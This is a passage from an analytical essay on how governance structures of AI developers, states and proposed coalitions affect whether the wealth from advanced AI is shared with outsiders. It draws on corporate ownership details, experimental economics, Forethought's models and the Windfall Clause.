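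The Foundation is a charity, so it must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue it if it doesn't. Its stake is therefore the closest thing to a binding promise among these companies. But its purpose, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to cover almost any spending. The Foundation first pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, with no deadline. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves.

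OpenAI had once promised more. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and everything above the caps was to go to the non-profit. The restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. Suppose that the caps had added up to $1 trillion and that the non-profit received nothing until investors had reached them:

| Total value to divide | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
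|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The change made the charity better off if OpenAI became merely a very successful company, but if its AI produced extraordinary wealth, the charity's share would fall from nearly everything to about a quarter. OpenAI made the original promise when such wealth seemed unlikely, and withdrew it as investors began putting in tens of billions of dollars.

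OpenAI's non-profit board has also had a decision reversed despite its formal control. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A board that voted to give away the company's profits might face a similar revolt, since employees own shares too.

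OpenAI may soon have more shareholders to answer to. It filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It later postponed the listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). In a post published alongside the June filing, Altman argued for distributing AI broadly instead of leaving it to a few companies or governments (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*). That is a promise of access to AI, which OpenAI could keep while charging for every use.

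### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a more ordinary company with an elected board. But its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each and together hold a little over half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, so the two control Alphabet if they agree. When Google first sold shares in 2004, Page and Brin told investors that they intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want a single company to control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

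Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta alone. He owns about 13% of the company but has about 60% of the votes, so he can choose the whole board. In 2025 he wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone but would have to be careful about which models it gave away. His personal promise is larger than anything the company has offered. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives.

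Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk still holds most of its votes. xAI started out as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, and few people noticed for more than a year. In 2012, Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a public but unenforceable promise to give away more than half of one's fortune.

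The personal promises of Zuckerberg and Musk look as generous on paper as those of Anthropic's founders. Zuckerberg's and Musk's promises are hard to compare with a company's because they cover only their own shares. If Zuckerberg kept his pledge in full, about 13% of Meta's value would go to causes he chose, while the OpenAI Foundation started with about 26% of OpenAI. The difference in reliability may matter more, since Zuckerberg can change his mind at any time, while the Foundation's directors would have to defend a change of purpose to two attorneys general.

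Anthropic's share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public. The main difference from Zuckerberg and Musk is that Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and don't elect most of the board.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

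The one-page accord is about safety. It says each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this. None of these commitments concerns sharing money or access. In the passages that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, the closest thing to a promise to share is a hope of building "a positive future for the American people and the world".

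Trump called the AI "constitution" "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The independent committee it requires would be less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, directors need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats, so those who displeased him could lose theirs.

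The accord matters a little for sharing because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that these might become law. Rivals who already meet could one day discuss what they owe outsiders, but nobody has yet announced plans to do so.

### China's leadership

China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the Communist Party could take control of the technology. The Party's top bodies are the Politburo, which had 24 members when it was last chosen in 2022, and its seven-member Standing Committee. On paper, both make decisions collectively, because the Party's constitution requires committees to settle major questions by discussion and majority vote. It also forbids personality cults. Deng Xiaoping and other leaders strengthened these norms after Mao's death to stop one man from dominating the Party again. Under Hu Jintao,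 who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, members of the Standing Committee each ran their own policy area, and Hu's role was closer to a chairman's than a ruler's.

Xi Jinping has reversed much of this. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. In 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader with a Standing Committee full of his allies. Politburo members must report to him in writing every year. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, a Politburo member and the country's most senior general. In Weeks's terms, China seems to have moved from a machine, in which insiders can hold the leader to account, towards a boss regime, in which the leader dominates them.

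The meetings are closed, so nobody outside the Party knows how often Xi's colleagues talk him out of something. Xi is 73, and his death or retirement could bring back collective leadership, as Stalin's death did for a while in the Soviet Union. Whether one person or a group would control Chinese AI may therefore be different in ten years.

China has made more explicit offers to other countries than the American companies have. In 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which affirms every country's equal right to develop and use AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. These offers cover training, technology and a voice in setting rules,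 but not a share of the proceeds, and none is legally binding.

Chinese companies have shared something more concrete than a pledge by publishing the weights of many models, the numbers a computer needs to run them. Anyone can download and use these without permission, and nobody can take the copies back. But the companies, or the Party, can stop publishing weights when a model becomes valuable enough to keep private.

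### A coalition of democracies

No group of states has a joint project to build advanced AI. The most detailed discussion of how one might share power comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can, could become a world government without anyone intending it. The project's board would decide what values and instructions the AI followed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the board might gain enough technological superiority to overpower every other state. Its control would then be secure, in the sense that it would give power back to others only if it wanted to.

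Forethought's note recommends several features for that case:

- **Membership.** Democratic governments run the project together, so that the others can resist if one of them turns authoritarian.
- **Votes.** Each country has a fixed number of votes, weighted by factors such as size. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
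- **Term.** The arrangement is temporary, and members must renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.
- **Non-members.** Other countries receive major benefits from the AI and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

The note gives no figure for the benefits and doesn't specify who would guarantee them. The case for them is also mainly prudential. Countries that fear a foreign world government might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack the project, so the members should give them reasons not to. But a coalition with secure control would no longer have to worry about these threats. Forethought also points out that a coalition could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips, which would leave the remaining countries with less to bargain with. So the coalition would have less reason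 to deliver the benefits after it succeeded than it had to promise them beforehand.

Forethought says all people should benefit, and it prefers a coalition to one government partly because more people would have a stake. But it doesn't think including everyone in the decisions matters as much. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. These ratios may be a fair measure of how many moral views the project would represent, but they are a poor guide to how outsiders would fare. When the Congo passed from Leopold to Belgium, control went from one man to the government of more than seven million people, but the Congolese still had no share in governing it.

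The note tentatively lists features that would be desirable if a world government were likely, without claiming that they are best overall. Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) guessed that merging all Western projects into one would probably be harmful. Competing companies have to sell better AI to more people at lower prices, which spreads the benefits even if no one is generous. A single project could also promise wide access, but it could more easily break that promise if no rival was ready to take its customers.

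States have begun cooperating on AI in a narrower way. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the United States and several allies first signed in December 2025, covers the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its opening commits the signatories to prosperity for "our peoples" but makes no commitment to other peoples.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to spread ownership of AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a company that sells shares to people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Different classes of shares could carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Laws, treaties and data centres in several countries would make it hard for the host government to seize the company. Outsiders would receive their part of the profits as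 owners, under property laws that courts already enforce, so they wouldn't need a promise of generosity.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 if Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, and he estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares.

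Both numbers are close to the maximum, though. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and the poorer half of humanity, about 4 billion people, owns only a percent or two. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, the company's payouts would be divided in the same way. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he thinks the realistic alternatives would give them even less. He adds that taxes on the profits, and charities or governments that bought shares on poor people's behalf, would spread the money further.

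Bostrom also argues that the exact shares might not matter. If AI eventually let people settle space, an investor might own 1,000 galaxies. By giving away 0.1% of them, the investor could provide everyone alive with about ten solar systems. Bostrom thinks at least one of today's large investors is probably that generous. This case resembles the committee in which each member controls part of the wealth. If 1,000 investors each had a 1% chance of being generous, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was generous would be about 99.996%. A board voting on a single pool of money would not offer this protection. But Bostrom warns that people's generosity might change after such an upheaval, and that many people care about having more than others, not only about having enough.

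Anthropic's listing partly shows how this might work. Anyone with access to American stock markets can now buy a share of its future profits, but public investors can't outvote the Trust or the founders. Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely as well, so the listing comes much closer to his ideal on profits than on control.

The existing bodies and the two proposals compare as follows:

| Body | Who decides, and how | Whom they answer to | What they have promised outsiders |
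|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven directors; the Trust elects four, and the founders have 50.1% of most other votes | The Trust, the founders and shareholders who can sue | A legal duty to weigh humanity's benefit, with no fixed amount; the founders' personal pledge of 80% of their wealth |
| OpenAI | A board whose members the Foundation appoints | The Foundation, which answers to two attorneys general | The Foundation's stake (about 26% in 2025) for charitable purposes, including a $25 billion pledge without a deadline |
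| Alphabet | A board; Page and Brin together hold most votes | Each other, and shareholders who can sue | A 2004 intention to give about 1% of equity and profits |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, who holds most votes | Shareholders who can sue | Nothing fixed from the company; his personal pledge of 99% of his shares |
| xAI | Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes | Shareholders who can sue | Nothing fixed from the company; his personal pledge of more than half his fortune |
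| Chinese Communist Party | Majority vote on paper; Xi dominates in practice | The Party's Central Committee on paper | Non-binding offers of technology, training and cooperation |
| Coalition of democracies (proposal) | Member governments with fixed, weighted votes for a limited term | Their own voters | Major benefits for non-members, with no amount or guarantor |
| AI company with worldwide shareholders (proposal) | Shareholders, according to the votes their shares carry | Shareholders and the host government | Profits for anyone who buys shares; taxes and charity for the rest |

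## Would control by a group make sharing more or less likely than control by one person?

There are two arguments that a single ruler would share more than a group. One is that groups are more competitive than individuals, and the other is that someone with nothing left to fear would grow kinder over time. The argument for a group is that when more people have power, they are more likely to include generous people, who can pool their efforts to help outsiders.

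### Do groups share less?

The argument from the laboratory needs four claims to be true:

1. Groups compete more than individuals in mixed-motive games.
2. Boards, ruling parties and coalitions behave like the groups in those games.
3. Groups are also less generous than individuals when outsiders are powerless.
4. The difference remains when sharing costs the controller very little.

The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for groups that are new to a game. The second has much less support, since neither the foreign policy experiments nor the history of dictatorships and the Congo suggests that committees are harsher than single rulers.

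Groups gave powerless outsiders clearly less than individuals did in one dictator-game experiment and about the same in three others.

Nobody has tested the last claim. Whether it holds depends on which of the groups' motives would remain once giving cost them almost nothing.

### Which motives survive secure control and abundance?

Secure control would remove any reasonable fear of outsiders, but some suspicion might remain out of habit. According to *Guns Germs and Tribal Social Identities*, people often automatically see encounters between groups as competitive and hostile, and this reaction doesn't require a real threat.

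Members of a controlling group could also come to fear each other. A committee member whom no outsider can threaten may still lose her seat to a colleague. If her colleagues consider generosity to outsiders disloyal, she has a reason to vote against it. A single ruler whose AI obeys nobody else doesn't have this problem.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out the usual argument that abundance should weaken greed. The more people spend on themselves, the less each extra dollar improves their lives, but the benefit of each extra dollar spent on others falls much more slowly. So even someone who cares only slightly about others should give away most of a large enough fortune. In prisoner's dilemma terms, abundance would make the conflict of interest milder, and Wildschut and colleagues found that groups and individuals differ less when the conflict is mild.

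Forethought doubts that the argument is very strong. Some selfish wishes never run out, since a person might want a thousand more years of bliss, or a thousand more copies of himself, as much as the first thousand. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would bring in roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return, while the Innsbruck students gave 19% of a few euros. The comparison is rough, because the students were dividing a windfall and some billionaires plan to give most of their money later. Still, it offers little support for the idea that wealth by itself makes people share a larger part of what they have.

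Abundance does least to satisfy the desire for relative standing. Suppose a controller has 1,000,000 units of wealth and outsiders have 100. Giving them 10,000 units would make them about a hundred times richer and cost the controller only 1% of its wealth. But the controller would go from being 10,000 times as rich as the outsiders to 98 times as rich. A controller that cares about comfort would hardly notice, but one that cares about being much richer than everyone else would lose most of what it values.

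This motive also seems somewhat stronger in groups, which in Wolf's experiments pursued it as long as it didn't reduce their own earnings. Staying ahead of powerless outsiders reduces only the outsiders' earnings. So this motive is the most likely reason for groups to keep sharing less than individuals after danger and scarcity have ended. But the 2015 experiment found only a small difference in how people rated this motive, which doesn't suggest a large gap in sharing.

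A committee could be more generous because its members care about their standing relative to one another. If one of nine equal owners gives away half her share, she falls behind the other eight, but if all nine vote to give away half of a common fund, nobody's rank changes. Rich people who hold back because their peers do might therefore agree to a joint gift that none of them would make alone.

Loyalty to members should also matter less once the members have plenty, but how soon that happens depends on the size of the group. Suppose a group's leaders felt they owed each member $1 million a year before outsiders got anything. That would cost $7 million a year for a committee of seven, but $100 trillion a year for the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. The world economy now produces only slightly more than that in a year.

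### Do more powerholders help outsiders?

Forethought has published two models in which outsiders may benefit when more people hold power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a model of how rare altruists could affect the distant future. It sorts powerholders into three types:

- **Bodhisattvas** want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. The name comes from Buddhism, where it describes someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of others.
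- **Rivals** want the same resources for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- **Easygoers** want a good life for people in our own galaxy and don't care much about the rest.

In the model, the powerholders auction off the universe after AI has made space travel possible. Easygoers bid up the prices of nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap ones further out. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B ÷ (R + B) of its possible value.

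Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A small group will probably contain neither, and the distant galaxies then go to nobody who would use them well. Once a group is large enough to contain some of each, the expected share is a half. With N powerholders picked at random, the expected share is ½ × (1 − 0.9998^N):

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
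|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 9 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 or more | 50% |

In this case, a committee of nine does nine times as well as one ruler, but both do so badly that the difference hardly matters. The meaningful gains come from sharing control among thousands of people.

Forethought guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. Multiplying the low figures implies that one person in a million is a bodhisattva, and multiplying the high ones implies one in four. At the high rate, a committee of nine would very likely include one.

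The model also assumes that each powerholder controls their own resources, as Bostrom's investors would, and can trade with the others. On a board that votes on a single fund, the majority can ignore a bodhisattva and, as Forethought points out, even ban things a minority values highly. So the argument supports dividing the wealth among many owners much more than putting a committee in charge of all of it.

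For people alive today, the easygoers may matter most. They would be the great majority of powerholders, and according to Forethought they may want a pleasant world for everyone nearby. If so, outsiders on Earth could do well under almost any controller, even if most of the universe's potential went to waste. This goodwill is an unexplained assumption in the model, so the model gives no reason to expect more of it from a committee than from a single ruler.

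### Paying for something that everyone values a little

The other model concerns moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people value a little for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical million people who each own a galaxy. Each cares a thousand times as much about a private project as about a good that everyone values. Acting alone, they all spend everything on their private projects. If they all agreed to fund the shared good instead, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, making them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

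Suppose each person values a unit spent on the shared good as much as m units spent on herself. If N people each give up one unit, each loses 1 and gains N × m, so the deal is worthwhile for them only if N is at least 1/m. When m is 0.01, that takes 100 people. A committee of nine would need an m of about 0.11. One ruler would need an m of at least 1, so he would have to care about outsiders' gains at least as much as his own.

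This is the same reasoning that made a team willing to give when each euro was worth eight to the recipients, applied to a larger group whose members have no special loyalty to one another. Each member's sacrifice brings in everyone else's, so no one has to become more generous.

Forethought gives an example with $100 trillion in total. People want some ordinary goods, which soon lose their appeal, and private projects, which never do. They care about the shared good only one five-billionth as much as about their private projects:

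| Who controls the money | Ordinary goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this example, a committee of nine would spend nothing on the shared good, like the ruler. It would take five billion people acting together for a group to spend anything on it.

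Groups find it hard to act together because each person would like everyone else to pay while she keeps her own money. This is why governments fund most public goods through taxes. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread widely but that people should still have a government able to tax them for the goods they vote for. If wealth were divided among millions of owners with no such government, outsiders could get nothing.

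A group also does not always agree to fund the good that most people share. Forethought considers nationalists who value their country's benefit 100 times as much as a universal good. Each would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people, because the national deal is worth ten times as much to them (100 × 1 billion versus 1 × 10 billion). Loyalty could likewise lead a board or coalition to use a strong ability to cooperate for its own members and against outsiders.

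### How many powerholders would be enough?

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought combines several such considerations and estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out other reasons to spread power, including fairness and the kind of people who tend to seize it. It also warns that the result depends heavily on guesses.

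One of Forethought's considerations favours even a small group over a single ruler. People may think better about their values when equals disagree with them, and a dictator may hear only from yes-men. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, the size of a board or a party's leadership.

The estimate assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought calls this a major limitation, especially for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be close colleagues with similar backgrounds. In the model of bodhisattvas and rivals, nine such colleagues with only as much variety as two strangers would do little better than one ruler. They also might not challenge each other's views much.

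So the case for more powerholders counts against both a single ruler and a small committee. It gives some support to a coalition of states, but only if the member governments take account of their many citizens. If a few ministers who think alike make the decisions, the number of people they represent doesn't help.

### Would one secure ruler grow kinder?

Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who commented on drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. They reasoned that, with AI's help, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

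A more modest version of the argument doesn't require the ruler to care about philosophy. Most people wish others more good than harm. Past rulers did terrible things because they feared for their lives, needed money or had bad information, and a ruler with secure control of a very capable AI would have none of these problems. Being kind would then require almost no sacrifice. Because people's characters change with their circumstances, decades of safety might also make the ruler a better person.

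The experiments give some support to the claim about goodwill. Most of the Innsbruck students gave a stranger something when they decided alone, and very few of the Slovak students paid to hurt one. But someone who takes sole control of advanced AI will probably have beaten rivals for it, and may be more ruthless than most people.

The part about bad information has the strongest historical support. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple deliveries of meat to the state in a single year. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, and production collapsed the next year. An honest and capable AI could have told Khrushchev at once that the plan would fail.

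Fear explains little of Leopold's conduct, since he was in no danger from the Congolese and never set foot in the Congo. He wanted money, and a ruler with an advanced AI would have less need to extract it from anyone. But people also take things that are hard to replace, such as land. Settlers in North America drove out Native Americans for their land and had little need for their labour. As long as an AI economy remained on Earth, its ruler might want outsiders' land too.

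The ruler would also have to want honest advice. Forethought observes that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. People may also avoid learning things that would oblige them to act against their own interests. An obedient AI would make this easier, because the ruler could order it to stop raising uncomfortable subjects. It also wouldn't resign in protest or speak to journalists, as human advisers sometimes do.

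Direct evidence that security improves people's characters is hard to find, because nobody has ever had this kind of power. Comfort could also make a ruler complacent. Many people question how they live only when something goes wrong, and a secure ruler might never have that experience. Any improvement might take decades, and by then the ruler's early decisions could have done lasting damage, as happened in the Congo.

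The argument also doesn't clearly favour one ruler over several. If safety and plenty make people kinder, they should make committee members kinder too, though committee members may still have to compete with each other. A single ruler would have the advantage only if that competition was fierce. A small group whose members got along would be just as secure and would depend less on one person's character.

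A sole ruler might have another, speculative reason to be generous, which Forethought discusses under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The universe may contain vast numbers of other decision-makers who reason much as he does. If so, his choice to fund something that they all value is evidence that they will fund it too, and he might see a small sacrifice as part of an enormous joint gift. This would give even a dictator a reason to act like one member of a large group. But he would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, and the things he and those distant minds all valued might not include the welfare of people on Earth.

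### Average generosity and the worst case

A controller can be more generous on average and still be more dangerous. Suppose the optimists are right about 90% to 99% of the people who might take power, and the other 1% to 10% are cruel, meaning that they would make outsiders suffer on purpose. The table shows how likely it is that cruel people get their way:

| Arrangement | If 1% are cruel | If 10% are cruel |
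|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% | 10% |
| Majority of nine members chosen independently | About 1 in 80 million | 0.09% |
| Majority of nine, with a 50% chance that all are alike | 0.5% | 5% |
| Nine members with separate shares (chance that at least one is cruel) | 9% | 61% |

A majority vote stops a generous minority from giving and a cruel minority from doing harm. If people own separate shares instead, the rare altruists can give freely, but the rare sadists can also do as they please with theirs.

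Adding powerholders also raises the chance of including someone destructive, and how bad that is depends on how much harm one person can do with part of the wealth. Forethought adds "destroyers", people who would ruin everything if they could, to its model of bodhisattvas and rivals, and supposes that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. At the higher rate, the expected share of value with 10,000 powerholders falls from 43% to about 16%, and with 100,000 it falls to almost nothing. On these assumptions, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, since the others would probably see the danger coming and prevent it.

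Powerholders with separate resources can also threaten each other. Forethought gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat them to extort money from someone who does. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good. A sole ruler has no equals to extort, so this danger comes with dividing power.

The figures for the majority vote hold only if the committee keeps sharing power, which the Soviet leadership under Stalin did not. A committee's protection therefore depends on its stability. In the most pessimistic case, a committee that collapses always ends up under a cruel member if it has one. If 10% of people are cruel, that would happen in 61% of collapses, and a committee with more than about a one in six chance of collapsing would be more likely to produce a cruel ruler than picking one person at random.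 But the worst person doesn't win real power struggles so reliably, and someone who seized power alone wouldn't be a random pick either.

### When would each kind of controller share more?

A lot depends on how people's selfish wishes behave as they get richer. Forethought compared one ruler with many people under several assumptions about this. Here is an example of the kind that favours a ruler. An AI yields 1,000 units of wealth, each person in control wants 10 units and has no use for more, and each values a unit given to outsiders at 0.01 of a unit of their own:

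| People in control | Given to outsiders if they act together | Given to outsiders if each acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 |
| 9 | 910 | 910 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

The ruler gives away almost everything because he has only himself to satisfy. Each extra member adds 10 units of private wants, until the group exceeds 100 people. In groups larger than that, a joint gift is worth more to each member than what they would keep, so they give away everything if they can act together. If they can't, they give nothing, because each person's share is below 10 units.

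With a million units instead of 1,000, the ruler would give 99.999% and the committee of nine 99.991%. So if private wants have a limit, abundance leads one ruler and a small committee to share almost the same fraction. If private wants have no limit, neither the ruler nor the committee will give anything unless they care about outsiders a great deal, and only a large body that acts together will share.

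Many people today seem to fit neither pattern. Forethought notes that people rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. They seem to set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes. If controllers did the same, neither their wealth nor their number would change the average share that outsiders received, unless the group decided by majority vote, which would follow the median member's wish rather than the average.

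A single controller is therefore likely to share more than a committee when that person is known to be generous, when generous people are a minority and the committee would vote on a single shared fund, or when members answer to supporters who expect them to put their own side first. A committee is likely to share more when most of its potential members are generous, or when the generous ones can give from their own shares or trade for their colleagues' votes. Forethought expects such trades to work best between people who want different things. Two directors who care about poor countries might support the others' plans for the company in return for a gift to those countries, but they would have little to offer colleagues who only wanted more money.

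Outsiders who know nothing about the candidates face a trade-off. A small committee might give somewhat less than one person would, but a stable committee whose members don't all think alike would also be much less likely to be cruel. Someone with little to lose might reasonably gamble on a single ruler being generous, but people who already live fairly well have more reason to prefer the committee.

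## Which rules would make a collective controller more likely to share?

The founders of a board or a coalition can write its rules before it controls anything valuable. They could require members' votes to be published, make leaders answer to outsiders, give outsiders seats, let each member give away a separate share, or promise outsiders a share in advance. Experiments give some reason to think each of these rules would increase sharing, though none of the experiments involved a group with secure control.

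### Published votes

If votes are public, members can't hide behind the group. In the 1995 experiment by Schopler and colleagues, members competed less when they expected the other group to see their votes. But public votes would also be visible to the members' own side, and in the 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, people competed more when they had to answer to their own side. Neither experiment tested votes that both sides could see.

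How much a director cares about an audience probably depends on what it can do to her. Shareholders can vote her out and party leaders can end her career, but powerless outsiders can only think badly of her. A committee could publish a member's votes only after she had left, so that colleagues couldn't punish her for generosity while she served. A selfish member might still feel some shame, though probably less than if her votes were published immediately.

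### Leaders who answer to outsiders

The accountable leaders who competed more in Pinter and colleagues' experiments answered only to their own members. A leader who also needed outsiders' approval would have to find a gift that both sides could accept. Suppose members would remove her for giving more than 15 units out of 100, and outsiders would remove her for giving less than 12. She could keep her job by giving between 12 and 15. If the outsiders insisted on at least 30, no gift would let her keep her job, and she might as well please whichever side could do more for her afterwards.

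Billions of outsiders can't easily act together to remove a leader, so somebody else has to hold the leader to account on their behalf. The attorneys general who can sue the OpenAI Foundation come closest to doing this, but only voters in California and Delaware elect them.

### Seats for outsiders

A committee could instead reserve some of its seats for delegates who represent outsiders. Take the committee of nine that decides by majority, where each ordinary member is generous with probability 0.3, and suppose that the delegates always vote to share:

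| Seats held by outsiders' delegates | Generous votes needed from ordinary members | Chance that the committee shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 10% |
| 1 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 19% |
| 2 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 35% |
| 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| 4 of 9 | 1 of 5 | 83% |

Even a small minority of delegates makes sharing much more likely, because each replaces a member who would probably have voted no. Two delegates are enough to make the committee slightly more likely to share than a single ruler, who would share 30% of the time.

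Delegates might also change how the ordinary members feel. In the experiment by Cason, Lau and Mui, groups cooperated far more after succeeding at a task with members of the other group. But the two groups were students of equal standing, and a committee might treat a permanent minority differently. The ordinary members could make decisions before the meeting or insist on choosing agreeable delegates. The delegates might also grow loyal to the committee that gave them their position.

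### Separate shares

In the earlier example of nine members with different wishes, separate shares raised the total gift from 5 units to 20, because generous members could give without anyone's permission. But students in Falk and colleagues' study became more selfish when a joint donation needed everyone's contribution. Separate shares avoid that problem only if each gift does some good by itself, as cash payments to poor people do. A project that needs most members' money could still fail.

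A matching scheme could make separate gifts more attractive. Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* reported in 2023 that Anthropic gave three shares to charity for each share an employee donated, up to half of the employee's shares. Charity therefore received four shares for each one donated, so an employee would want to donate if she valued a share held by a charity at more than a quarter of a share of her own. A committee could vote once on the matching rate and let each member decide how much to give. The dictator-game experiments compared private choices with joint ones, but they didn't compare giving from a common fund with giving from a fund that members had divided among themselves.

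### Promises made before anyone has won

A promise to share future earnings costs less, on average, when those earnings are unlikely. A company with a 1% chance of earning $1 trillion gives up an average of $5 billion by promising half of it. If its chance rises to 50%, the same promise costs $250 billion. Developers who expect to promise something therefore have a reason to do it early.

Rivals could also use promises to share as insurance. Suppose five developers each have a one in five chance of winning 100 units, and the winner has agreed to give 10 units to each of the four losers. Each developer still gets 20 units on average (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10), but none ends up with less than 10. However, most of humanity has no chance of winning, so it has nothing to offer in such a deal and would not be covered.

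*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the best-developed proposal of this kind. A company that signed the clause would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more to charity when they committed in advance, partly because people mind less giving up money they don't yet have. They acknowledge that the studies may not apply to companies themselves, but think they can apply to the people who run them.

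The amount owed would rise in steps, like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In a world economy of $100 trillion, this would come to:

| Yearly profit | Amount owed | Part of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
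| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 18% |
| $50 trillion | $21.8 trillion | 44% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration and thought the best ones might be very different. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profit, about 0.06% of world output, was too small.

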